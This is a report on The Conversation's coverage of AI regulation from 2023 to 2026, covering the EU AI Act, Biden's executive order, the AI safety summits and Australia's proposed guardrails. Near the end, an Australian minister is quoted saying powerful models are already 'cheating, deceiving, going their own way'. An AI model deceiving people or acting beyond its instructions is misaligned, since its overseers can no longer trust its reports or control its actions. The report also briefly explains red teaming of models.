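# How The Conversation has covered AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

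## How The Conversation works and how its articles reach readers

The Conversation is a not-for-profit news site where academics write for general readers with the help of professional editors. It began in Melbourne in March 2011, and Este (2025), an editor at its UK edition, counts ten editions across 14 countries. The articles are free to read, and other outlets can republish them for free under a Creative Commons licence, so many readers find them in those outlets. Between 2023 and 2026, the site published articles on several attempts to govern artificial intelligence (AI): the European Union's AI Act, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park in England days later, and Australia's long debate over mandatory rules for high-risk AI.

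The Conversation's topic page, *Articles on Artificial intelligence (AI)*, already listed 1,388 articles around the middle of 2024. This report discusses only a selection of the site's articles, so it cannot show how often the site's authors took one view or another.

### Who writes, who edits and who pays

The Conversation's own history of its first decade credits the idea to Andrew Jaspan, a former editor of the newspaper The Age. The Nobel laureate Peter Doherty had complained to Jaspan that journalists misreported him, and wished for someone to help him put his ideas in words everyone could follow. Jaspan and his co-founder, Jack Rejtman, proposed to treat a whole university as a newsroom, with academics as the reporters, each working with an editor. Four Australian universities, the Victorian state government and the national science agency, CSIRO, provided the first funding. *Making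 science part of ‘The Conversation’* (Rademan, Joubert and Guenther, 2026) dates the later editions: the United Kingdom in 2013, the United States in 2014, Africa and France in 2015, Canada, Indonesia and New Zealand in 2017, Spain in 2018, and Brazil and Europe in 2023.

The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) apply to every edition. Authors must work for an accredited university or research body or have a formal connection with one. They are normally at least doctoral candidates, or they teach or have an active research profile. Except in unusual cases, they may write only on subjects where they have significant research expertise. A lobbyist or an AI company's policy chief ordinarily cannot write for the site without also holding an academic post.

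UK editors directly commission around 75% of articles, according to a guide for academics from The Conversation, and the rest come from pitches by academics and university press offices. The question behind an article on a new law or a summit may therefore well have come from an editor. Rademan and colleagues, however, describe the African edition as a platform where academics take the first step. Articles are usually short, and training slides for researchers (The Conversation, 2026) describe pieces of 800 words that appear within a few days to a week. In The Conversation's *Impact Report* (2026), the Australian editor, Misha Ketchell, describes editors taking a technical journal article and rewriting it in plain English. The lead author must then approve the result, including the headline, pictures and captions.

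An individual article may take a side. Editors must publish a range of views over time, but they need not give every view equal weight. They generally will not consider an article that only tries to rebut an earlier one, so academics who disagree about AI law tend to make their cases in separate articles and seldom answer each other point by point. The opinions belong to the academics who write the articles, and their views on the AI Act or any other subject should not be attributed to The Conversation.

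Universities supply The Conversation's authors and a good part of its money. According to The Conversation's *Stakeholder Report 2025*, universities and research partners provided 39% of the Australian and New Zealand edition's funding that year. Reader donations, trusts and foundations provided 52%, and sources such as job listings, training courses and newsletter advertising provided 9%. The US edition has an annual budget of $6.1 million and depends more on philanthropy. The Conversation's *2025 Impact Report* ranks foundations first among that edition's funders and universities second. Rademan and colleagues recall that established media at first doubted the site's independence because of its ties to universities. The Conversation says in *10 ways we are different* that funders have no say over editorial decisions. This is the organisation's own claim, but the variety of funders makes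 it easier to believe.

### The disclosure statement

Each article carries a disclosure statement. The Conversation requires authors to declare any affiliation or funding that is relevant to their subject, or that someone could perceive as relevant. This includes research funding, political affiliations and shares in a company that the article concerns. An AI researcher writing about a proposed law would have to declare a grant from a company that the law would bind.

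A conflict of interest does not usually prevent publication, because the rule on conflicts exists mainly to inform readers. If the conflict is too serious, the editor should consider another author. Editors must also tell their manager when they have a clear connection to an article. An author who conceals something may be excluded from the site in future. That is a fairly mild penalty, and the system relies heavily on authors' honesty.

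### Republication

The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* let other outlets reprint an article for free if they credit the author, the author's institution and The Conversation, and link back to the site. Online copies must also include an invisible one-pixel counter, which shows The Conversation and the author where people read the copy. Outlets may replace the pictures and adjust the text for time, place and editorial style, but they need the author's approval for more substantial changes and for translations. The guidelines contain no rule on headlines and don't require outlets to reprint the disclosure statement.

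The Conversation reports that more than 1,100 outlets republished articles from its Australian and New Zealand edition in 2025, and that more than 1,000 outlets a month republish its articles in the United States. Its most striking example, an article on a recall of the drug atorvastatin, drew 1.7 million reads in less than a week, over 80% of them on other sites. The organisation picked that case to advertise its reach, and the share of reads on other sites may be much lower for an ordinary article on AI law. Some articles also reach officials. The Conversation's *2025 Q4 Impact Report* records that a report for a European Parliament committee cited an article on the AI model Grok by Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology.

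### What reprinting does to an article

President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two Conversation authors responded within days. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, welcomed the order but doubted anyone could police the most powerful models. Anjana Susarla, a professor of information systems at Michigan State University, thought the lack of a federal privacy law would limit the order's effect.

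Walsh's article changed little when other outlets republished it. Inforrm, a blog on media law, and ScienceAlert, a science news site, printed it almost word for word. Asia Times changed more, though most of its edits were stylistic ("advert" became "ad"). After noting that the order called on Congress to pass a bipartisan privacy law, Walsh had written, "Good luck with that, Mr President." Asia Times cut the joke, and with it his forecast that the call would fail. It also ran a picture at the top with a caption about people's tendency to treat AI systems as human, a subject Walsh never raises. All three outlets kept a passage in which "we" means Australians, although the licence would have let them adapt it. All three give Walsh's name and post at the end but omit his disclosure statement, so readers have to follow the link to the original to find it.

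The headline of Susarla's article changed when other outlets republished it. The Conversation's version was "Biden administration executive order tackles AI risks, but lack of privacy laws limits reach". PBS NewsHour, the news programme of US public television, labelled the piece as analysis and replaced the complaint about privacy laws with "and where it falls short". Boston Global Forum's reprint, *How Biden’s new executive order tackles AI risks* (2023), uses the PBS wording. The Fashion Law, a legal news site for the fashion business, published the article as Susarla's *The White House’s AI Executive Order* (2023), with only the complaint, "Lack of Privacy Laws Limits Reach", as its subtitle.

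The Conversation's headline mentions an achievement and names one gap. PBS's headline mentions the gap without naming it, and The Fashion Law's leaves out the achievement, although Susarla's opening there calls the order an important step. Boston Global Forum kept the more balanced headline but made the article itself more negative. It cut the sentence about an important step, along with most of what Susarla had written in the order's favour, including that it requires companies to test large models for harmful output and report the results.

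In the third example, a smaller edit changed the meaning more. In September 2024 Erica Mealy, a lecturer in computer science at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC), objected to the Australian government's wish that more people use AI. UniSC's reprint, *The government says more people need to use AI*, keeps the original headline, which ends "Here's why that's wrong". On Tech Xplore, a technology news site, the headline ends "Why that could be wrong".

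The new wording presents the original headline's judgment as only a possibility. Mealy does hedge in places (the case for using more AI "seems quite weak"), so the softer headline has some basis, but her conclusion is firmer than it suggests. Both headlines also omit that Mealy supported the government's move to regulate AI and objected only to the encouragement to use it. That omission matters more for the regulation debate, because someone who read only either headline could think she opposed the whole announcement.

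Authors approve the original headline before publication. The republishing guidelines are unclear on whether replacing it counts as editorial style or as a material edit, and it is not known whether Susarla or Mealy agreed to their replacement headlines. The article under its original headline is a safer guide to what an author thinks than a replacement headline.

### Studies of the authors and the readers

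In the most detailed recent study of The Conversation's authors, Rademan and colleagues examined all 5,392 articles that the African edition published in its first five years, from May 2015 to May 2020, and the profiles of the 3,560 people who wrote them. Social scientists made up 44% of the authors, and engineers and other applied technologists 3%. About 57% of the authors were men. While 68% wrote only one article, 66 people wrote more than ten each.

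The team also interviewed 21 authors in early 2022. The interviewees valued the right of final approval, and most thought the site less sensational than mainstream media. But about half found the editing difficult because it took time and sometimes altered their meaning. Three had withdrawn articles, either because editors changed too much or because they lacked the time to finish. Several worried that 800 words left too little room for evidence. The sample is small, and most of the interviewees worked in South Africa. Still, the word limit and the approval rule apply well beyond Africa, and an academic who has to explain a long statute in the week it appears probably faces the same pressures.

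*Does engagement predict research use?* (Zardo, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) analysed 7,772 responses to the Australian edition's annual reader survey. Of these readers, 71% had used articles to inform discussion or debate at work, and 53% to change their own behaviour or attitudes. Far fewer had used them to support an existing decision (17%) or to develop policy, strategy or similar documents (15%). Politicians, policy officers and government employees had 3.2 times the odds of people in other roles of using an article to develop policy or strategy. Keen readers probably answered more often than casual ones, because The Conversation offered the survey through its own website, newsletter and social media. The Conversation also wrote the questionnaire, with Zardo's input, and Zardo and colleagues could not calculate a response rate.

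Research on The Conversation's African edition, summarised by Stellenbosch University (2021), found that mainstream media more often republished articles on politics or economics. AI regulation seems to fit that pattern, but this is a guess, because a search found no studies of The Conversation's AI coverage.

### Four terms from the regulation debate

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. A spam filter might face no special duties, while a program that ranks job applicants might face many, and lawmakers might ban a few uses outright. How strictly a use is regulated therefore depends largely on who classifies it and how.

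High-risk AI is AI used where errors can seriously harm people, such as in hiring, policing or health care. Laws and proposals define the term differently, so a product can count as high-risk in one country but not in another.

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Walsh, writing in 2023, meant the models of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whether AI is "high-risk" depends instead on how people use it, so a crude program that scores prisoners for parole may be high-risk without being frontier AI.

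An executive order is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, which is why Walsh saw Biden's order as a way around a deadlocked legislature. A president cannot use one to create a statute, but can use powers Congress has already granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies notify the government when they train frontier models. A later president can revoke the order just as quickly.

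## The EU AI Act, the US executive order and the Bletchley summit

### The European Parliament's vote of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act. Negotiators from the Parliament, the European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still had to agree on a final text. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, explained the draft in The Conversation. His main point was that the law would be risk-based and regulate particular uses of AI rather than AI itself.

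Cristianini described the draft's four tiers of risk. Uses with an "unacceptable" risk would be illegal, such as predictive policing, in which software estimates from personal information how likely someone is to commit a crime. Face recognition on live street cameras was a more controversial addition to this tier, and the draft would allow it only after a crime and with a judge's permission. The high-risk tier covered AI that could control access to education, jobs, credit or health care. Society might well want such systems, he wrote, but their makers would have to disclose information about them, register them in a database and accept monitoring or audits. Limited-risk systems carried lighter duties, and a chatbot's operator would mainly have to tell users they were dealing with a machine. He named the minimal-risk tier without describing it, although most AI systems pose limited risk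 or none, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

He offered lay readers the example of a mortgage. People in the EU should be able to trust that someone has checked that the software behind a lending decision does not discriminate by sex or ethnic background.

Cristianini contrasted the draft Act with recent petitions that warned of a "risk of extinction" from AI. He argued that if risk means expected harm, governments should concentrate on outcomes that are both harmful and probable, and so put pollution before an asteroid strike. He also complained that the petitions gave no detail about what to look out for or what to do now. The draft Act covered both, and he judged that it had "less flash but more substance" than the warnings, though it was far from perfect.

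The asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks, because expected harm depends on severity as well as probability, so an unlikely catastrophe can still matter more than a likely but minor harm. The comparison also works only if AI is about as unlikely to destroy humanity as an asteroid is. Many of the petitioners would dispute that, and Cristianini gives no estimate of his own. His complaint about missing detail is stronger because it holds whatever the probability.

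He expected the law to pass by the end of 2023. Parliament endorsed the final text a few months later, on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46, as The Next Web reported in *EU finally adopts AI Act, marking a ‘new era’ for artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Act entered into force that August. The final Act kept the four tiers, but it also contains rules for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission (2024) expected to apply a year after the Act entered into force. Those rules apply to a model whatever people use it for, so the idea that the law regulates only uses fits the tiers better than it fits the final Act.

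The first bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them weeks before the deadline. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release of 29 June 2026 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Cristianini had worried about the original timetable because nobody could know what AI, or the world, would look like in 2027. The checks he described for mortgage software will now become compulsory in December 2027, four and a half years after he wrote about them.

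The EU gave its reasons in the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing high-risk systems. As a result, compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The amendments also softened some duties permanently. Companies previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Machinery will follow separate safety rules. The law became stricter in one respect. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

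Critics objected to the amendments for opposite reasons. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, pointed out that the Act is not retroactive, so the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right that the basic design remains, but the delay has practical effects. For example, a job applicant whom a biased program rejects in early 2027 will lack protections that the original timetable promised.

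A search for Conversation articles on the Act's adoption or the 2026 amendments found none, though the site may well have published some.

### Two views of President Biden's order

Toby Walsh and Anjana Susarla both welcomed the executive order of 30 October 2023 but expected it to fall short, for different reasons.

Walsh, in The Conversation, called the order a "grab bag" of initiatives, some good and others "half-baked". The order covered eight areas, from safety standards to jobs, and harms ranging from deepfakes to the possible extinction of humanity. Walsh thought fears of extinction were overblown and worried they might distract people from misinformation and inequity. He objected that the order required the military to use AI ethically without saying what that meant, at a time when the Pentagon was developing swarms of cheap autonomous drones. He also thought it failed to protect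 elections from AI-made propaganda, and cited reports that deepfakes may have influenced a recent vote in Slovakia.

He argued that a company could train a frontier model overseas, where the US government has little reach, and that open-source developers could build one together from many countries. He thought policing such work would be difficult and "perhaps impossible", so he expected the order to change the government's own use of AI more than it changed business. He also recommended parts of the order to Australia, including guidance to landlords and government contractors on avoiding discrimination by algorithms.

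The argument about evasion is reasonable for future developers but less convincing for the companies Walsh named. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all headquartered in the United States, and the order asked them only to notify the government and share test results. Walsh blurred this point by writing early in the article that companies would have to prove their models safe before release, which sounds like a licensing system, and describing the lighter duty to report only later.

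Susarla saw more value in that duty. She explained "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, such as advice on selling drugs. She argued that reporting the results mattered because most makers of large models disclosed too little and companies did less on ethical AI than they claimed. She hoped the order would create ways to hold them accountable. She was less impressed by its rules on AI-generated content, which would require federal agencies, but not private companies, to label theirs.

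Her main reservation was that the United States had no federal privacy law, and she thought that without one the order might do little to make AI companies protect personal data. She also warned that knowing how a system works does not necessarily explain why it reached a particular decision. The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which she compared to assuming that anyone who can read a recipe will understand the result. The example slightly weakens her case for a federal privacy law, because it comes from the kind of law she wanted the United States to adopt.

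Susarla treated the testing of large models as a safeguard against everyday harms, while Walsh associated it with a danger he thought exaggerated and a rule he thought unenforceable. Susarla also wanted Congress to legislate, but Walsh expected it to remain deadlocked and ended his article by envying "the presidential power to get things done".

The same power let President Trump rescind the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office, which halted the requirement to share safety test results, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The order had lasted less than 15 months. Neither Walsh nor Susarla had warned readers that the next president could revoke it, a serious omission with an election a year away. Susarla's preference for legislation has held up better than Walsh's admiration for executive action,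 since a president cannot repeal a statute alone, but she had argued for a statute to protect privacy and did not mention durability.

Three days later Trump issued his own AI order, under which agencies would review Biden-era initiatives. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, told Fortune (2025) that the order seemed "backward looking". The Senate later voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the vote returned attention to state legislatures. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration threatened to withhold funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules, according to the technology site Built In.

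Susarla returned to the subject in The Conversation on 6 August 2025, writing in *How states are placing guardrails around AI* that state legislatures were now "where the action is". All 50 states had introduced AI legislation that year, and the Senate vote left them free to continue. Her account was accurate at the time, but the states' position became less secure in December 2025, when Trump signed an order that sought to impose a moratorium on state regulation, according to *Seven Key Challenges for States Shaping AI Policy in 2026* by Auton AI News. By March 2026 members of Congress were backing a bill to repeal the order.

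### The Bletchley summit

The UK government organised the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 around the risks of frontier AI. Just before it opened, Walsh wrote in his article on the US order that the summit now looked like "somewhat of a diplomatic talk fest in comparison". He could not yet judge what the delegates would agree, and any meeting would look weak compared with a binding order.

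Three academics gave a fuller assessment in The Conversation: John Tasioulas, who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford; Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale; and Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Namibian newspaper Republikein reprinted their article as *Bletchley declaration on AI safety a good start*. They were less enthusiastic than that headline suggests. They welcomed the summit, but thought the value of its declaration might be "largely symbolic".

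They had initially worried that a summit on "safety" would draw attention to the risk of extinction and away from discrimination, job losses, disinformation and the environmental impact of data centres, and that it would exaggerate that risk relative to climate change and nuclear war. They had also worried that governments would treat regulation as a technical problem for experts in industry and the state to solve. They conceded that these worries proved somewhat misplaced, and pointed out that the declaration also covered human rights and sustainable development.

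That breadth created a new problem. Tasioulas and two colleagues criticised the declaration's list of concerns for naming both privacy and human rights, although privacy is a human right, and both ethics and fairness, although fairness is part of ethics. A list like this does not help a government decide what to do when two of the values on it conflict. Tasioulas and colleagues wanted the public to take part in those decisions and warned against a "top down process dominated by technocratic elites". In their view, experts, including those at the big technology companies, should advise but not choose or rank the values.

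The article proposes no procedure for this, such as a citizens' assembly or referendum, and ends by asking how public deliberation could enter the process. It reports that at the summit the UK announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate frontier models, leading companies agreed to open their models to scrutiny, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to chair a body reporting on the technology's risks. It suggests that the summit's biggest achievement was perhaps China's participation.

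Cristianini, Walsh and the three Bletchley authors took roughly the same side on extinction, and none of them set out the opposing case in detail. A brief search found no Conversation article defending the summit's focus on frontier risks, which is weak evidence that none exists. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more favourable. It calls the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance and credits the UK with defining its scope precisely. Someone who read only these Conversation articles would have learned that many experts thought the frontier focus too narrow, but not much about why the British government had chosen it.

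Governments met again in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted a further summit in 2026. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford treats the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as one continuing conversation, but by Paris the word "safety" was no longer in the title. More than 60 governments, including China's, signed a declaration there in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), even though the United Kingdom had started the summit series.

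The Paris declaration covered human rights, sustainability and the future of work, which are close to the concerns Tasioulas and his co-authors had wanted governments to take up. But in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, he said the two refusals to sign were perhaps more significant than the declaration itself. He attributed Britain's refusal to its alignment with Washington and its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. In 2023 he and his colleagues had called cooperation with undemocratic states a key challenge for democracies, but in Paris China signed and the democracies disagreed among themselves.

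### Comparing the EU, the United States and China

Two further articles in November 2023 compared the new rules. In *Who will write the rules for AI?*, Fan Yang, then a research fellow at Melbourne Law School, and Ausma Bernot described a race to regulate AI (Yang and Bernot, 2023). They argued that governments regulate it partly to limit foreign influence. They quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, who said that America must not let China "write the rules of the road". The EU wanted to depend less on the United States.

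The EU was writing one comprehensive law, while China regulated one technology after another, starting with recommendation algorithms and moving on to deepfakes and generative AI. Yang and Bernot saw advantages in China's approach, because officials learn as they go and can respond to new risks. But narrow definitions make it easier for companies to work around the rules, while broad ones can put very different systems under the same duties. Yang and Bernot did not choose between the two approaches.

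They also warned that regulation can protect big companies from competition, because smaller firms may struggle to pay for compliance. They concluded that national interests would outweigh shared ethics, and that international tension would probably hinder binding global rules. They noted that China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration on the summit's first day but was excluded from public events on the second.

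Much of this has held up. The refusals in Paris fit their account of national interest better than they fit the hopes that followed Bletchley. Their criticisms of AI laws in general also resemble the EU's reasons for amending the Act in 2026. The amending regulation extends some of the help for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. It also rewrites the definition of a "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk, because the old wording was unclear and could have covered too much. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component.

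Alina Patelli, a senior lecturer in computer science at Aston University, published her comparison on 14 November under a headline that began "AI: the world is finally starting to regulate artificial intelligence". The article, which a legal news site reprinted as *Global AI Regulations* (Patelli, 2023), linked each set of rules to national circumstances. It connected the US order with worries about cyber-defence, and China's rules with the state's hold on private companies. The EU and the UK were trying both to encourage innovation and to reduce risk. China's rules went furthest into daily life, banning fake news and the use of personal data to charge some customers more for essential services.

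Like Tasioulas and colleagues, Patelli was concerned about who writes the rules. She thought technocrats had developed the EU Act without enough public involvement, and called it naive to trust technology companies to police themselves. But she viewed the Bletchley declaration more favourably than they did, as a joint plan that echoed the EU Act rather than an unstructured list. Their reading was more careful on this point, because the declaration committed governments to cooperate but contained nothing like the Act's tiers or duties.

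For lay readers, Patelli compared AI with medicines and nuclear power, two heavily regulated industries whose quality standards might offer lessons even though AI differs from both. She also made the most specific proposal in any of these articles, that new AI systems could start in the EU's high-risk category and move down as people learned about their effects. This would reverse the Act's usual approach, under which a system is high-risk only if its use fits a listed category. Patelli offered the idea as a way to support innovation, but did not explain how developers would benefit from facing the heavier duties first. The case for it is caution, which is also why regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. The EU has since eased its rules instead, by postponing the high-risk duties and narrowing one of the definitions that trigger them.

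## Australia moves towards mandatory guardrails, 2023 to 2024

Australia had no AI-specific law in 2023, and its government first proposed binding rules in September 2024. Academics commented in The Conversation at each stage, and most wanted the government to go further, though they disagreed about what was missing.

### The 2023 consultation and the interim response

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, opened a public consultation called Safe and Responsible AI in Australia on 1 June 2023. When reporters asked about bans, Husic said the government would consider them where there was a "clear high risk", according to AAP's *Australia considers ban on high risk AI technology*. The consultation closed on 4 August, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*.

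In *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?*, Walsh urged readers to use the eight weeks they had to respond. He also wanted the government to put millions or even billions of dollars into fundamental research so that Australia could compete in AI.

The government received more than 500 submissions and published its interim response in January 2024. It planned to concentrate on high-risk uses and leave most others alone. It also planned a voluntary safety standard, voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and a temporary group of experts to help it develop options for mandatory rules.

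Walsh called this "a little light and a little late" in The Conversation's *Australians are concerned about AI*. He doubted that voluntary guidelines would protect elections from deepfakes, and thought the government had done little about risks it had already identified, such as biased hiring software. He wanted more AI as well as stricter rules, and thought the biggest risk the government had failed to address was that Australia would miss out. By his count, Britain had committed more than £2 billion to AI and Australia less than A$200 million, about a twentieth as much for an economy a third of the size.

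Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences at RMIT University, supported rules for high-risk uses but thought the plan too narrow. In The Conversation the same week, she asked who would decide what counted as high-risk. She argued that risk depends on context, giving the example of knitting needles, which are harmless in everyday life but which airport security restricts on planes. She suggested adapting the procedure that Australian researchers follow before any study involving people. They identify who might be harmed, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, look for ways to reduce it, and weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, with oversight from an ethics committee.

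Given wanted a permanent advisory body, with social scientists as well as computing experts, to anticipate new risks and advise on uses below the high-risk threshold. She also wanted some regulation of low-risk uses, such as a requirement to watermark AI-generated content. The knitting needles example supports her first request well, because a temporary group cannot keep up with contexts that keep changing. It supports the second less, since a general watermarking rule would apply whatever the context. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) reported in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point* that the government later scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts.

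A stronger demand for regulation followed in March. For *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,141 people. Four in five thought preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, 86% supported a new government body for AI, and two-thirds would back a six-month pause in AI development. The researchers, all at the University of Queensland, concluded that the public wanted more than the "targeted and voluntary approach" of the interim response.

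Their article took catastrophic risk more seriously than the Conversation articles on the Bletchley summit had. But it relied mainly on the opinions of the public and of AI researchers, most of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from superhuman AI at 5% or more. It mentioned the planned expert group but not that the group would work on mandatory rules, which made the government's plan sound weaker than it was. Noetel is a volunteer director of Effective Altruism Australia, part of a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. He declared this role, and said it was not a conflict of interest, when he commented on the government's later proposal in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*.

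### The proposals paper of September 2024

The expert group included Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney and three other specialists named in the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). The group's work led to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), released on 5 September. Its proposed rules would bind developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service.

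Under the proposed test, an organisation would decide for itself whether its use of AI was high-risk. It would have to consider possible harm to people's human rights, their physical or mental health and safety, and their legal position or something similarly important. It would also consider harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be.

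Software that screens CVs for a job would count as high-risk, because it could discriminate or shut someone out of work, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The department also asked whether a fixed list of high-risk uses, like the EU's, would be clearer.

The government proposed a separate high-risk category for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The guardrails would apply to all such models, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. The government also asked whether a narrower threshold, such as the computing power used in training, would be better.

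The ten guardrails would require organisations to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the law
2. set up a process for finding and reducing risks
3. secure their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test AI before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee a system and step in
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content
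7. give people a way to challenge decisions or complain
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
10. assess and certify their compliance before release, and repeat this periodically.

The government offered three legal routes without choosing one. The first was to change existing laws sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, but many apply to companies that use AI and not to those that develop it, and few let a regulator impose duties before a product goes on sale. The department expected this route to be slow and to make existing gaps worse.

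The second route, a framework law, would set common definitions and guardrails, but these would bind nobody until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would enforce them with their existing powers, so some gaps would remain. The third route was a single AI act with its own duties, an independent regulator, and exemptions for sectors such as medical devices where the law was already strong enough. It would cover developers and make enforcement consistent, but it would require a new or expanded regulator and carry some risk of duplication. The department criticised the first route more than the other two.

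On the same day, the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which also has ten guardrails. The law firm Corrs' *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* describes the two documents as closely aligned. The standard took effect at once and offers advice to any organisation that uses AI, but nobody has to follow it. The mandatory guardrails would have needed legislation.

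The public had four weeks to comment on the proposals. Noetel complained in Scimex that this favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

### Does Australia need more people to use AI?

According to the government news release on Scimex, Husic justified the announcement by saying that more people had to start using AI and that this depended on building trust. Two Conversation authors responded to this within days, with opposing arguments.

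Nicholas Davis, a professor of emerging technology at the University of Technology Sydney, shared the minister's aim. In *How AI guardrails can help clean messy market*, Davis (2024) presented the guardrails as a way to fix a market in which buyers know too little. He described a company considering an AI service costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. It emerged within 15 minutes that the company had no reliable information on the likely benefit and did not know how its own staff already used generative AI. Economists call this information asymmetry. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they have no reason to pay more for the good ones, and poor products can take over the market.

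Davis wanted faster law reform but told businesses to adopt the voluntary standard without waiting for it. He expected suppliers to feel pressure to improve as more businesses did so. His own evidence suggests that this would not be enough, and it supports the mandatory guardrails better than the voluntary standard. He pointed out that sellers profit, at least in the short term, from keeping customers uninformed, and the sellers with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. He also cited an index in which 78% of organisations believed they were using AI responsibly but only 29% had the practices to match.

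Davis thought a lot of money was at stake, citing an estimate that AI and automation could add up to A$600 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030, or about 25% of its 2023 output. Walsh had cited the same sum in January but called it 40% of the economy. Davis's percentage was closer, because Australia's annual output was then about A$2.6 trillion.

Erica Mealy, whose article UniSC reprinted, asked why more people needed to use AI at all. She thought distrust was reasonable, given how often the systems made mistakes, and wanted people to learn when AI is the right tool. She also worried about privacy, because companies process much of Australians' data overseas and seldom make clear what they do with it, and about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment. She argued that encouraging people to use AI without educating them would make both problems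 worse.

Some of her evidence is now out of date. In 2024 she wrote that ChatGPT could not say which letters are in "strawberry", and that Google's Gemini had recommended putting glue on pizza. Leading models have since become far more capable, and officials now worry about other things. Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said in July 2026 that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". The proposals paper is also dated, because it described AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as limited or at an early stage. Mealy's point about automation bias has held up better, because people are more likely to stop checking a system that is usually right.

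Research supports one part of the minister's reasoning. Steve Lockey of the University of Queensland told Scimex that, in his team's surveys, people's belief that adequate safeguards exist predicted their trust in AI better than anything else the team measured, including AI's perceived benefits. Guardrails might therefore increase trust, and trust might increase use. But Mealy was right that the minister had only assumed that more use would be good for Australia.

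Neither article mentioned that the guardrails would apply to all general-purpose models or described the three legal routes, although the government was asking the public about both. No author discussed here argued that the guardrails went too far. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, however, acknowledged that record-keeping could be a major burden, especially for smaller businesses.

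### Gene technology as a model

Julia Powles and Haris Yusoff, of the University of Western Australia, thought the guardrails were far too weak. In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* (October 2024), they wrote that the proposal contained "no oversight, no consequences, no refusal, no redress". They wanted Australia to regulate AI as it regulates genetically modified organisms.

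Powles and Yusoff's description of the proposal is partly unfair. The guardrails included human oversight and a way to challenge decisions, although companies would run both. One of the legal routes included an independent regulator, and the government had asked whether it should ban some uses. But developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a system, and they might have been allowed to certify their own compliance. Powles and Yusoff were right that this left companies to judge their own risks.

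Under Australia's gene technology law, in force since June 2001, nobody may make, breed, supply or possess a genetically modified organism unless the law permits that particular activity. In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, a 2025 law review article, Yusoff explains how a researcher gets permission for activities such as testing a modified vaccine on patients.

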